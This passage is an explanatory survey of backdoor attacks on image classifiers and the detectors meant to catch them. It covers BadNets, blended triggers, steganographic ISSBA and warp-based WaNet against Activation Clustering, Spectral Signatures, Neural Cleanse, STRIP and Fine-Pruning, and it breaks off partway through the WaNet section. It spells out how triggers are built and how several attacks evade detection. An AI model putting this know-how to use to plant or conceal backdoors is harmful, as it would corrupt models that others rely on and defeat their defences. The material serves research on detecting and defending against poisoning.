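# Sample-specific and imperceptible backdoor triggers and the traces they leave in a network's activations

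## Backdoors, triggers and the two main ways of detecting them

A backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that somebody has trained into a machine learning model and that appears only when an input carries a particular signal, the trigger. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. In an image classifier, the trigger is a change to the picture that makes the model assign it to a class chosen by the attacker, the target class, regardless of what the picture shows. On ordinary pictures the model is about as accurate as one without a backdoor, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor.

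The earliest triggers were small patches, which a careful person could spot in the training images. Attackers have since built triggers that people do not reliably notice, and triggers that differ from one image to the next. A trigger that people cannot see may still leave a trace inside the network, because even a faint change to an image can alter the network's activations, the numbers it computes from that image. Researchers have looked for backdoors in two main ways. Activation-based detectors compare activations across inputs, while trigger reconstruction uses optimisation to search for a change that makes the model assign many inputs to one class. The original methods of both kinds date from 2018 and 2019. They were tested on patches and other fixed triggers, and they remain baselines for newer attacks and detectors.

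### The fixed-patch attack

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the attack that much later work uses as its reference point. They copied some of the training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, brightened one pixel (or a small pattern of pixels) in the bottom right corner of each copy, and labelled the copies as the target digit. Then they trained a network on the enlarged set without changing its architecture. They repeated this for all 90 pairs of source and target digits. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and on images with the bright pixel the network missed the target digit at most 0.09 percent of the time.

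A second experiment used American traffic signs and three triggers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Depending on the trigger, the backdoored networks classified 90 to 94 percent of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

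Gu and colleagues then examined the last convolutional layer of one traffic sign network (convolutional layers extract visual features). Three groups of neurons were active if and only if the trigger was present. This pattern was clear on a plot of the activations, at least for this trigger, which was a visible patch. A follow-up test suggests that these neurons helped cause the backdoor behaviour and were not merely correlated with it. After the researchers retrained the network's upper layers to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger lowered accuracy from 74.9 to 61.6 percent. Multiplying the input weights of the three groups by 20 lowered accuracy on triggered signs further, to 45.1 percent, and accuracy on clean signs to 68.3 percent.

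### Who trains the model

Gu and colleagues assume a training-control attack, in which the victim either hands all of the training to the attacker or downloads a model the attacker has already trained. The attacker may alter the data, change the learning rate or even set weights by hand. The victim receives only the finished model and checks its accuracy on held-out images. In a poison-only attack, the attacker can only slip some altered images into the training data, and the victim trains the model.

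The distinction matters for detection because it determines what the defender can examine. After a poison-only attack, the defender has the poisoned images and can search the training data for them, without knowing in advance which ones they are. In a training-control attack, the attacker keeps the poisoned images, and the defender has only the model and perhaps a few clean pictures. The attacker can also train the network in a way that hides the backdoor's traces. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) demonstrated this with an attack that concentrates clean and backdoor behaviour on the same neurons, leaving no separate group of "backdoor neurons" to find.

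A well-known poison-only attack comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. Their attacker knows neither the architecture of the network nor the rest of the training data. The attack mixes a second image faintly into the first:

x′ = α·k + (1 − α)·x

Here x is the original picture, k is the key pattern (a Hello Kitty cartoon in one version, random noise in another) and α is the blend ratio. With α = 0.1, a pixel of brightness 200 under a pattern pixel of brightness 100 becomes 190. On a face recognition task with around 600,000 images of 1,283 people, adding 115 blended images to the training set was enough to make the network identify over 80 percent of blended test images as the target person.

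That last figure is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. An attack needs both a high ASR and nearly unchanged accuracy on clean images. Chen and colleagues found that the ASR rises with α. An attacker may therefore prefer a small α for the training images, which somebody might inspect, and a larger one when using the backdoor. This means a trigger described as "invisible" can be hard to see in the poisoned training images but visible in the images that later activate the backdoor.

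### Imperceptible, sample-specific, non-reusable

Descriptions of advanced triggers often run three properties together, and they come apart easily.

A trigger is imperceptible if people do not reliably notice it in the image. The faint blend is imperceptible, but it is still a fixed trigger because the attacker adds the same k to every image at the same strength.

A trigger is sample-specific if the pattern the attacker adds differs from image to image. Such a trigger need not be imperceptible. For example, a program could generate a different arrangement of bright coloured stripes for each photograph.

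A sample-specific trigger is non-reusable if the pattern made for one image fails on others. The test is to paste the stripes made for photograph A onto photograph B and check whether the model still assigns B to the target class. A sample-specific trigger can still be reusable. If the network has learned to respond to stripes in general, each image has its own pattern, but every pattern works on every image.

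Making a trigger imperceptible hides it from a person looking through the training set, but does not by itself hide it from a program that reads activations. A sample-specific trigger is hard to find for a program that searches for one recurring pattern of pixels, and a non-reusable trigger is harder still, because a pattern taken from one image will not work on the rest. Early work did not expect non-reusable triggers. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treated reusability as part of what a backdoor is. It distinguished backdoors from adversarial examples (small changes that fool a model without a backdoor) partly on the ground that an adversarial change fits one image, while the same backdoor trigger works on arbitrary images.

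### Reading the activations: Activation Clustering

Each layer of a neural network turns the previous layer's numbers into a new list of numbers, called its activations. An image's latent representation is its list of activations at one layer, usually the one just before the output, where the network has reduced the image to the features relevant to its class. A latent signature is any measurable difference between the representations of triggered and clean images. Latent separation is a strong form of this, in which poisoned and clean images of the target class form distinct groups.

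*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) gives a reason to expect such groups. A backdoored network classifies both a clean speed limit sign and a stop sign with a trigger sticker as "speed limit", but for different reasons. The clean sign has the features of a speed limit sign, while the other has those of a stop sign plus the trigger, so their activations should differ.

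The method assumes that the attacker can poison the training data but does not control training. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training image through it, records the activations of the last hidden layer and groups them by label. Within each label, independent component analysis, which re-expresses data through a few statistically independent directions, reduces each image's activations to ten numbers. The k-means algorithm then divides the images of that label into two clusters.

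Clustering splits a class's activations into groups whether or not any images are poisoned, so the defender must still judge the clusters. The most reliable check that Chen and colleagues tried is to retrain the network without the doubtful cluster and have the new network classify it. The new network mostly gives clean images their training label again, but mostly assigns poisoned images to the class they came from. The cluster's score is the number of images that receive their training label divided by the number that go to the most common other class, and a score below 1 counts as poison. Poisoned clusters scored between 0 and 0.13, and clean ones scored 3.54 or more.

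Retraining is slow, so they also tried two faster checks. The first compares the sizes of the two clusters. When 15 percent of a class was poisoned, the class usually split 85 to 15, while clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30. The second is the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the other one. The scores of clean and poisoned classes overlapped, with clean classes scoring up to 0.11 and two poisoned classes scoring only 0.10 and 0.09.

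On MNIST with 10 percent of each class poisoned, clustering the network's activations separated clean from poisoned images with 99.97 percent accuracy. The same clustering applied to raw pixels reached only 58.6 percent, so the separation arises largely in the network. It also held up when Chen and colleagues merged several digits into one class or took the poisoned images from several digits.

These strong results come from an easy case, in which the triggers were visible and the poison made up at least 10 percent of the target class. Chen and colleagues suggest that the method works because a poisoned image largely resembles its class of origin, which the network must keep apart from the target class anyway. If so, the method should miss an attack whose poisoned images produce activations like those of the target class. There were also early signs that subtle triggers would be a problem.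 *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that images with a one-pixel trigger separate poorly from clean ones in feature space on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

### Reading the activations: Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also work with latent representations and a poison-only attacker, but they replace the clusters with a single direction. The procedure is short:

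1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the representations of all images with that label and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction along which these centred vectors vary most (the top singular vector, or top component).
4. Project each vector onto that direction and square the result. This is the image's outlier score.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks the attacker could have poisoned, and train a new network on the rest.

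It can work because a small group of vectors can dominate the variance if it lies far enough from the others, and the top component will then point towards that group. If a fraction ε of the vectors has a mean at distance Δ from the mean of the others, the separation adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line that joins the two means.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The triggers were single pixels, small crosses and L shapes. In most runs the removal step left at most ten poisoned images, often none, and after retraining the attack success rate was usually within about one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The same statistics failed to separate poisoned images from clean ones when computed on raw pixels.

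The exceptions were cases where the network had learned the backdoor poorly. With a grey pixel on pictures of planes and 250 poisoned images, 57 of the poisoned images survived, but the attack success rate (ASR) was only 74.2 percent. With 500 poisoned images, the ASR rose to 89.8 percent and only 7 survived. A brown pixel on pictures of cars gave the same pattern. The stronger backdoor left a stronger signature, so an attacker who makes the backdoor more effective also makes it easier to detect. Evidently, some activation-based detectors can catch one-pixel triggers.

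Other attacks did escape detection, including the one in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), which uses correctly labelled poisoned training images with no visible trigger. The experimenters ran Spectral Signatures directly on the poisoned class, which contained 100 of these images, and had it flag 135 suspects. Even with that help, it found none of the poisoned images for most class pairs and about half of them for one pair. The experimenters attributed the failure to a lack of separation between the poisoned images and the target class, and their plots support this explanation.

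### How large a shift is large enough

The figures in this example are the author's own calculation, not from an experiment. A class has 5,000 clean and 150 poisoned images, each represented in 64 dimensions, and the variance within each group is 1 in every direction. The poisoned fraction is 150/5,150, or 2.9 percent.

Suppose the trigger moves the poisoned vectors by 6 standard deviations, all in the same direction. By the formula, the shift adds 0.029 × 0.971 × 36, or about 1.02, to the variance in that direction, which roughly doubles it. This makes the direction easy to detect as the top component. Removing the 225 images with the highest scores takes out nearly all the poisoned images and about 75 clean ones. In the terms used in later comparisons, the elimination rate (the share of poisoned samples removed) is near 100 percent and the sacrifice rate (the share of clean samples removed)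 is 1.5 percent.

With a shift of 1.5 standard deviations the added variance is only about 0.06. In a finite sample some directions always have more variance than others by luck, and a real excess has to rise above that noise. A standard result from random matrix theory puts the level at which the top component begins to reveal a common shift at √(64/5,150), or about 0.11. Below it, the top component is close to a random direction and the scores are nearly useless. The break-even point is a shift of about 2 standard deviations. (The theorem that Tran and colleagues prove would guarantee success only from about 14.4 standard deviations here, so the method can work long before the proof applies.)

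If each poisoned vector still moves by 6 standard deviations, but in its own random direction, the movements almost cancel in the average and the extra variance spreads over all 64 dimensions, at about 0.016 in each. No direction then has noticeably more variance than the others, so Spectral Signatures cannot detect the poisoned vectors. However, their squared distance from the centre of the class averages 100, whereas for clean vectors it averages 64 with a standard deviation of about 11. A detector that measured distance could catch many of them.

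So one statistic can miss a weak or scattered signature that another detects. A sample-specific trigger changes different pixels in each image, but the network may respond to all those patterns with the same internal shift, so finding out whether the activations are scattered requires measuring them. Later activation-based methods, including SCAn and SPECTRE, apply more elaborate statistics to the same kind of data.

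### Reconstructing the trigger: Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse needs no poisoned data, only a finished model and a set of correctly labelled clean images, which suits the training-control setting. Wang and colleagues start from the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Making the model classify pictures of every other class as, say, "cat" should normally take a large change to the pictures, but if "cat" is the target class of a backdoor, a change no bigger than the trigger is enough.

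For each class in turn, the method searches for a mask m and a pattern Δ, the same for all images, which alter a picture x as follows:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel: 0 leaves the pixel alone and 1 replaces it with the pattern. The search minimises the sum

loss(target class, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

where f is the model and |m| is the mask size, the total of all mask values. The first term is small when the model assigns the altered pictures to the class under examination. The second penalises large masks. The weight λ changes during the search so that over 99 percent of the clean images end up in that class.

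The result is one mask size per class, and an abnormally small one is the sign of a backdoor. To decide what is abnormal, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median of the distances between the values and their own median. *BELT* (2023) describes the resulting anomaly index for the smallest mask, which amounts to

|smallest − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation for normally distributed data. A value above 2 marks the class as infected.

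In an invented example, ten classes have mask sizes of 20, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140. The median is 95 and the median distance from it is 25, so the denominator is about 37.1. The smallest mask is 75 below the median, so its index is 75/37.1, or about 2.02, just over the threshold. If that mask were 60 instead of 20, its index would be about 0.94 and the model would pass as clean. With the other nine masks unchanged, the smallest must be below about 21 to raise an alarm, so the verdict depends on how much the clean classes vary as well as on the trigger.

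Wang and colleagues tested the method on six infected models for digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. In a face recognition model with 1,283 classes, the method also flagged 23 classes that the backdoor did not target. The method takes longer when there are more classes, and the full search on that model took 5.2 hours on a single graphics processor.

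The search may return a trigger that differs from the attacker's. For square patches in the corner, it recovered a similar trigger, usually a little smaller. But in a model with a patch of size 3,481, it found a mask of size 311 in a different part of the picture that exploited the same backdoor. This does not harm detection and may even help, since any small shortcut is enough to flag the model.

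The method has trouble when no small shortcut exists, or when one exists for reasons other than a backdoor. The faint blend is an example of the first problem. It fits the formula exactly, with m = α everywhere and the cartoon as the pattern. But on a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a blend at α = 0.1 has a mask size of about 102, while a solid patch of 4 by 4 pixels has a mask size of 16. In the invented example, 102 would be in the middle of the mask sizes for the clean classes. The search might still find a smaller mask that triggers the same backdoor, but it isn't guaranteed to.

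A reconstructed trigger can succeed almost every time for a class that nobody poisoned. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), for example, the search on CIFAR-10 produced a pattern that looked like an actual airplane, and the model classified it as one. The paper also reports that the search can get stuck in poor solutions and miss even the patches that the method was meant to catch.

A trigger that varies from image to image poses a more basic difficulty, because the search allows only one mask and one pattern. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) object to this assumption of static patterns in pixel space and search outside pixel space instead.

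### STRIP, Fine-Pruning and the use of old baselines

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), another early defence that appears regularly in the same comparisons, checks inputs while the model is in use. It blends each incoming image with a series of other images and flags the original if the predicted classes have low entropy, meaning that the model keeps giving the same answer whatever the blend. The method relies on a trigger that works on any image. With such triggers, it missed under 1 percent of triggered inputs overall at a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

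Fine-Pruning is meant to disable a backdoor without first checking for one. Liu and colleagues delete neurons that stay dormant on clean images, then briefly retrain the network on clean data. In the best cases, this reduced the attack success rate to 0 percent while lowering clean accuracy by 0.4 percent.

Researchers still use all of these methods. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies Spectral Signatures in models that process program code. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which presents an attack on pretrained vision models, includes Neural Cleanse among its tests, with 300 optimisation steps per class and an anomaly score based on the MAD. A new attack that evades these baselines breaks assumptions made for fixed triggers, but it may still leave a signature that a different measurement would detect.

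## A hidden text string as the trigger: the ISSBA attack

Steganography means hiding a message inside something ordinary, such as a photograph. In 2019 researchers used a simple form of it to hide a backdoor trigger in the lowest bits of an image's pixels. The invisible sample-specific backdoor attack (ISSBA), presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2021, uses a neural network to hide a string of text in each poisoned image. The string is always the same, but the pixel changes differ from image to image.

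### Text in the lowest bits

A colour image stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, each in eight bits. Changing the last bit of 142 turns it into 143, a difference people can't see. Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, used these last bits to store text. Their program turns each character into eight bits and writes them over the last bits of the picture. If it runs out of room, it continues in the second-to-last bits. Their standard text was the word "Apple" repeated 100 times, which is 500 characters or 4,000 bits. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has only 3,072 last bits, so the rest of the text goes into the second-to-last bits.

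Neural networks can learn to detect this kind of steganography even though people cannot, a known weakness that the attack exploits. Longer texts are easier for the network to learn but change the image more. On CIFAR-10, the network needed 300 passes through the training data to learn a 200-character trigger, but only 11 to learn a 600-character one.

In a test on German traffic signs, the 500-character trigger made the network classify 92.6 percent of stop signs as speed-limit signs. In a control that changed the labels of the selected training images without hiding text in them, the ASR was zero, so the network had learned to respond to the hidden text.

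This is a training-control attack because the attacker retrains an existing model and chooses the training settings. The trigger is also fixed, since every poisoned image has the same text in the same places.

### How ISSBA makes its trigger

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, assume a weaker attacker, who can only poison some of the training data and knows nothing about the victim's network or training settings. The attack has four steps:

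1. The attacker trains two networks together on clean images. The encoder takes an image and a string and returns a slightly altered image. The decoder takes the altered image and tries to recover the string.
2. The attacker picks a string to stand for the target class, such as its name, hides it in some of the training images with the encoder, and labels those images as the target class.
3. The victim trains a classifier on this data in the usual way.
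4. To activate the backdoor, the attacker runs a new image through the encoder with the same string.

The encoder and decoder follow the design of StegaStamp, a system that hides data in photographs so that it survives printing and re-photographing. Their training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

2.0 · pixel difference + 1.5 · perceptual difference + 0.5 · critic loss + 1.5 · message loss

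The pixel difference measures how far the altered image's pixel values are from the original's. The perceptual difference, known as LPIPS, approximates human judgement by comparing the activations that the two images produce in a separate pretrained network. The critic loss is high when another network can distinguish altered images from originals. The message loss measures the decoder's errors in recovering the string. The encoder could write the string visibly across the image if it minimised only the message loss, and could return the image unchanged if that loss were left out.

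The attacker no longer needs the decoder once the encoder is trained, but training the two together forces the encoder to embed the string in a form that a single network can recover from any image. That probably also makes the trigger easy for the victim's classifier to learn.

Li and colleagues give a formal definition of "sample-specific". Let G(x) be the poisoned version of an image x, and T(G(x)) the trigger it contains. The attack is sample-specific if, for every two different images xᵢ and xⱼ,

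T(G(xᵢ)) ≠ T(G(xⱼ))

The faint blend does not qualify because its pattern is fixed. However, the condition is easy to meet, since two patterns that differ in a single pixel satisfy it. It also allows a pattern made for one image to work on another.

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), who used the same kind of encoder in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, point out that the key to the backdoor is the encoder together with the string, so a defender who extracts the noise from one poisoned image does not have the key. This attack is somewhat less convenient than BadNets because the attacker has to run each new image through the encoder, whereas the yellow note in BadNets works on any stop sign.

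### Success rates and what "invisible" means

Li and colleagues tested the attack on a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 200 classes and 500 training images per class. They also tested it on faces of 100 people from MS-Celeb-1M, with 380 images per person. They poisoned 10 percent of the training images and trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. On the faces, the ASR was 100 percent, and accuracy on clean images was 96.5 percent, compared with 97.3 percent for a model without a backdoor. Poisoning 2 percent of the training images was enough for an ASR above 95 percent on both datasets.

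The results on ImageNet, where a model without a backdoor had an accuracy of 85.8 percent, were as follows:

| Attack | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | PSNR (dB) | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (white square) | 99.7 | 85.9 | 25.6 | 236 |
| Blended (faint square) | 95.8 | 85.1 | 45.8 | 23 |
| ISSBA | 99.5 | 85.5 | 27.2 | 83 |

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is a common measure of how close an altered image is to the original:

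PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

Higher values mean smaller changes. ISSBA's 27.2 decibels correspond to a typical change of about 11 brightness levels out of 255, and the blended attack's 45.8 decibels correspond to about 1.3 levels. By this measure, ISSBA alters the image far more than the blended attack and only slightly less than a clearly visible solid white square.

The comparison is misleading because PSNR averages the error over the whole picture. The blended trigger was a 20 by 20 pixel square, mixed in at 10 percent strength, in a 224 by 224 pixel picture. It covers 0.8 percent of the picture, so it barely affects the average, although pixels inside the square typically change by about 15 levels. Li and colleagues note that the square is quite obvious, especially on a dark background, while their own images look natural. ISSBA spreads its noise over the entire picture,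 and the encoder's training discourages noise that looks out of place.

That makes PSNR a poor test of whether people notice a trigger, but it doesn't establish that they miss ISSBA's. The paper offers sample images as evidence, but no experiment in which people try to pick out the altered ones. Other researchers also use "invisible" and similar words loosely. Wei and colleagues call their triggers imperceptible at 26.4 to 27.4 decibels. In *IU*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) design invisible triggers that are specific to each target class instead of each image, and they put most invisible attacks between 26 and 34 decibels.

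Which of two changes to an image counts as less visible can depend on whether PSNR or a perceptual measure is used. In *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how much several systems change an image when they hide a message in it. StegaStamp stayed closer to the original than a system called RoSteALS by PSNR (31.9 against 28.4 decibels), but was further from it by the perceptual measure LPIPS (0.055 against 0.031, where lower is closer).

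### ISSBA against the early detectors

Li and colleagues argue that existing defences rely mainly on the assumption that every poisoned image contains the same trigger. They tested several of these defences against ISSBA, including Neural Cleanse, STRIP, Fine-Pruning and Spectral Signatures.

Neural Cleanse reconstructed patterns similar to the real square trigger for BadNets and the blended attack, but meaningless patterns for ISSBA. On ResNet-18, ISSBA also had a lower anomaly index than the other attacks.

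The result on the faces was different with another network, VGG-16, where ISSBA had the highest anomaly index of the three attacks. Li and colleagues still count this as a failure of Neural Cleanse, because the pattern it recovered did not resemble the trigger. That is reasonable if the defender wants to know what the trigger looks like. But a defender who only wants to detect a backdoor can use the index, and the original tests of Neural Cleanse had already shown that a pattern unlike the real trigger can reveal a backdoor.

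STRIP was also less effective against ISSBA. STRIP blends another picture into the input, which probably damages the hidden string, though the paper does not test this explanation.

Fine-Pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean images. Removing the least active 20 percent in the last convolutional layer reduced the blended attack's attack success rate to below 10 percent, while ISSBA's stayed above 95 percent. This suggests that ISSBA's backdoor relies on neurons that clean images also activate, so a search for neurons used only by the backdoor would probably fail. Triggered images could still shift the activity of the shared neurons consistently.

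Of these tests, only Spectral Signatures checks directly for such a shift, and the evidence from it is limited. Li and colleagues plotted the outlier scores of 100 images, about half clean and half poisoned. The poisoned images should have scored higher, but the clean images had unexpectedly large scores. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that ISSBA resists the method.

There is another possible explanation, which the paper does not discuss. Poisoning 10 percent of 100,000 training images produces 10,000 poisoned images, all labelled as the target class, which has only 500 images of its own. About 95 percent of the class is then poison. Spectral Signatures measures each image's distance from the class average, and here the average lies very close to the poisoned images. If the two groups are a distance Δ apart and ε is the poisoned fraction, then

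distance of poisoned group from average = (1 − ε)Δ

distance of clean group from average = εΔ

With 10,000 poisoned and 500 clean images, the clean group is 20 times as far from the overall average as the poisoned group. The scores are squared distances, so along the line between the groups, the shift contributes 400 times as much to the clean images' scores as to the poisoned images' scores. A strong latent signature would therefore give clean images the high scores, which fits what Li and colleagues saw.

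This explanation applies if they computed the average over the poisoned target class. If they used only the 100 plotted images, the groups were about equal in size, and neither would stand out as a minority. In both cases the method was used outside the conditions it was designed for, since poison made up at most about 9 percent of the class in the original experiments by Tran and colleagues. So the test shows that Spectral Signatures would remove the wrong images in this setting, but not whether clean and poisoned images have similar activations. Later independent tests, including those of a detector called Beatrix, answered that question.

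### Noise made for another image

Li and colleagues also checked whether the noise made for one image works on another. For each test image x, they picked a different image x′ at random, took the noise the encoder had made for x′, and added it to x:

x + T(G(x′))

The ASR fell from 99.5 to 23.3 percent on ImageNet, but only from 100 to 98.1 percent on the faces. ISSBA's triggers therefore mostly fail when reused on ImageNet but almost always work when reused on faces, even though both versions of the attack fit the definition of sample-specific. Even 23.3 percent is well above chance, since a model without a backdoor assigned essentially none of the triggered images to the target class.

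The lowest-bit attack shows how a pattern made for one image can fail on another, even when the message is the same. In an invented example, the message is 1, 0, 1, and even pixel values store a 0 while odd values store a 1. Picture A has the values 142, 87 and 200, which the program changes to 143, 86 and 201 to store the message, so the added pattern is +1, −1, +1. Picture B has the values 51, 120 and 33, which already encode 1, 0, 1, so its pattern is 0, 0, 0. If the attacker adds A's pattern to B, the values become 52, 119 and 34, which encode 0, 1, 0, so all three bits are wrong. With a longer text and two unrelated pictures, about half the bits would be wrong.

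ISSBA's encoder learns a more complicated way of writing the string, but the same principle could explain the result on ImageNet. The noise depends on the image it is added to, and the string is readable only when the noise and image match.

Li and colleagues suggest that faces behave differently because facial features are so similar. The face images were also all aligned and cropped the same way. The encoder may produce nearly the same noise for every face, making the trigger close to a fixed pattern, or the noise may vary and the classifier may have learned a response broad enough to accept all of it. Measuring how similar the noise patterns are would help distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues don't report this. ISSBA doesn't train the classifier to reject mismatched noise, whereas the input-aware attack, which they describe as concurrent work, enforces non-reusability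 during training.

Other experiments in the paper suggest that the classifier learns one shared feature even though the pixel patterns differ. Li and colleagues used the encoder to add triggers to 1,000 photographs from another collection, Microsoft COCO, and to 1,000 images of random noise. The ASR was at least 99.9 percent for both kinds of image, on classifiers trained on either dataset. Random noise contains no objects, so the classifier must have been responding to something the encoder adds regardless of the picture. The paper does not report how the classifier treated the same noise images without a trigger, which leaves some doubt about the noise result. The photographs are better evidence, because 1,000 varied photographs are very unlikely to all be classified as the target class without a trigger.

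All the poisoned training images had been through the same encoder, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the encoder's general style of noise rather than the string itself. Encoding test images with a different string would distinguish the two explanations, but Li and colleagues don't report such a test.

It may not matter for an activation-based detector which explanation is right. If the classifier turns all these patterns into one internal feature, the activations of poisoned images should shift in a common direction. Spectral Signatures can detect this shift when it is large enough and poisoned images are a minority of the class.

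### Watermarks as triggers in an image-editing model

Work on image editing gives more direct evidence on hidden messages and internal representations. Chen and colleagues put a backdoor into InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. When the input contains a hidden watermark, the model produces an image chosen by the attacker, regardless of the instruction. The watermark is always the same 100-bit message, and, as in ISSBA, a neural network writes it into the picture.

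They compared three watermarking systems, with 10 percent of the training data poisoned:

| Watermark | ASR (%) | False activations on clean images (%) | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | 95.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| RoSteALS | 89.4 | 0.3 | 28.4 |
| VINE | 55.2 | 11.4 | 37.9 |

StegaStamp works better than RoSteALS even though RoSteALS changes the pixels most, so the size of the pixel change does not explain the order. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how far each watermark moves the picture's latent representation, the compressed version that InstructPix2Pix works with. StegaStamp moved it furthest, which fits their hypothesis that a larger latent change makes a more effective backdoor.

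The comparison covers only three watermarks, so it can't establish a general rule. The systems also differ in other ways. For example, Chen and colleagues trained StegaStamp themselves but used published versions of the other two. Their attack also requires control of training, because it adds a loss term. Without that term, StegaStamp's ASR was only 62.4 percent.

The result is also hard to apply to classifiers because Chen and colleagues measured the change in the model's compressed input, before the part of the model that generates the edited picture. This shows how strongly the watermark reaches the model, but not how the model responds after learning the backdoor. Activation-based detectors for classifiers usually use activations near the output, where training may have amplified a faint input signal into a large shift. It is probably still true for classifiers that a trigger has to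 make some difference inside a network for the network to learn it, and that pixel measures are a poor guide to the size of that difference.

Some evidence from classifiers is consistent with this. Lin and colleagues calculated an index of how consistently a trigger's average shift in the layer before the output favours the target class over all the others. Their weakest triggers scored 0.48 and had an ASR of 1.1 percent, while their strongest scored 6.50 and had an ASR of 93.1 percent. Between these extremes, a higher score did not always mean a higher ASR. One set of triggers scored 3.42 with an ASR of 77.6 percent, and another scored 4.27 with an ASR of 62.6 percent.

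When Lin and colleagues plotted features from the later layers in two dimensions, those of clean and poisoned images largely overlapped. They take this to mean that a defender can hardly tell the two apart. But a two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in the activations, so a consistent shift could exist without being visible in it.

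## A slight warp as the trigger: the WaNet attack

ISSBA adds faint noise to a picture, whereas WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, ICLR 2021) moves parts of the picture by tiny distances without adding anything. Nguyen and Tran argue that people easily spot added content, such as noise or stripes, but are bad at noticing small geometric distortions, which neural networks detect well.

WaNet uses an elastic warp, which stretches the picture smoothly by different amounts in different places. A simpler distortion, such as tilting the whole picture, would be a poor trigger because photographs of the same scene from different angles already differ in this way, so a clean photograph could look exactly like a triggered one.

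### How the attacker makes the warp

The attacker creates one warp and applies it to every image, both during training and later to activate the backdoor. Creating it takes four steps:

1. Spread a grid of k by k control points evenly over the picture. For each point, draw two random numbers between −1 and 1, one for the horizontal displacement and one for the vertical.
2. Divide all the numbers by their mean absolute value and multiply them by a strength s. The average displacement at the control points is then s, whatever the random draw.
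3. Interpolate smoothly between the control points to get a displacement for every pixel.
4. Shorten any displacement that points outside the picture, since it could leave a suspicious blank edge.

If R stands for the random numbers, ↑ for the interpolation and φ for the shortening, the result is

M = φ(↑(s · R / mean|R|))

M is the warping field, a list of two displacements for each pixel. The triggered version of an image x is

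x′ = W(x, M)

The function W builds the new picture pixel by pixel. For each pixel, M gives the place in the old picture to take the colour from. That place usually falls between pixels, so W takes a weighted average of the nearest pixels' colours.

Nguyen and Tran used k = 4 and s = 0.5. The warp is therefore generated from 32 random numbers, which interpolation expands to 2,048 for a 32-by-32-pixel image. The displacements appear to be in pixels, in which case a control point moves by half a pixel on average along each axis and by about one pixel at most. Based on sample images, Nguyen and Tran consider the warp almost invisible when k is below 6 and s is below 0.75.

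### One warp, different pixel changes

Suppose two neighbouring pixels have brightness 100 and 140, and M moves the sampling point for the first one half a pixel to the right. Its new value is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 140 = 120

so it becomes 20 levels brighter. In another picture, the same two pixels show clear sky and both have the value 100. The average is still 100, and nothing changes. In a third picture the values are 140 and 100, and the first pixel becomes 20 levels darker. The displacement is half a pixel in all three cases.

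A fixed warp therefore changes edges and fine texture but leaves flat areas alone, so the pixel changes depend on where each picture has its edges. This makes WaNet's trigger sample-specific even though the field M is the same for every picture. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) calls the trigger "image-specific", which fits the pixel changes, while *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) calls the perturbations "input-agnostic", which fits the field.

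The warp is also a trigger that Neural Cleanse cannot represent. Its mask-and-pattern formula computes a pixel's new value from only the old value and a constant, while a warp also uses the neighbouring pixels, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce the warp on every image. But another small change can activate the same backdoor, and Neural Cleanse found such a change in Nguyen and Tran's first models.

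### Why the network also trains on other warps

Nguyen and Tran first trained networks in the usual way, on clean images plus a share of warped images with the target label. These networks were accurate on clean images and had a high ASR, but Neural Cleanse flagged them. For the target class "airplane" on CIFAR-10, it reconstructed a pattern of only a few scattered points. On a clean model, it needed a much larger pattern, shaped roughly like an airplane.

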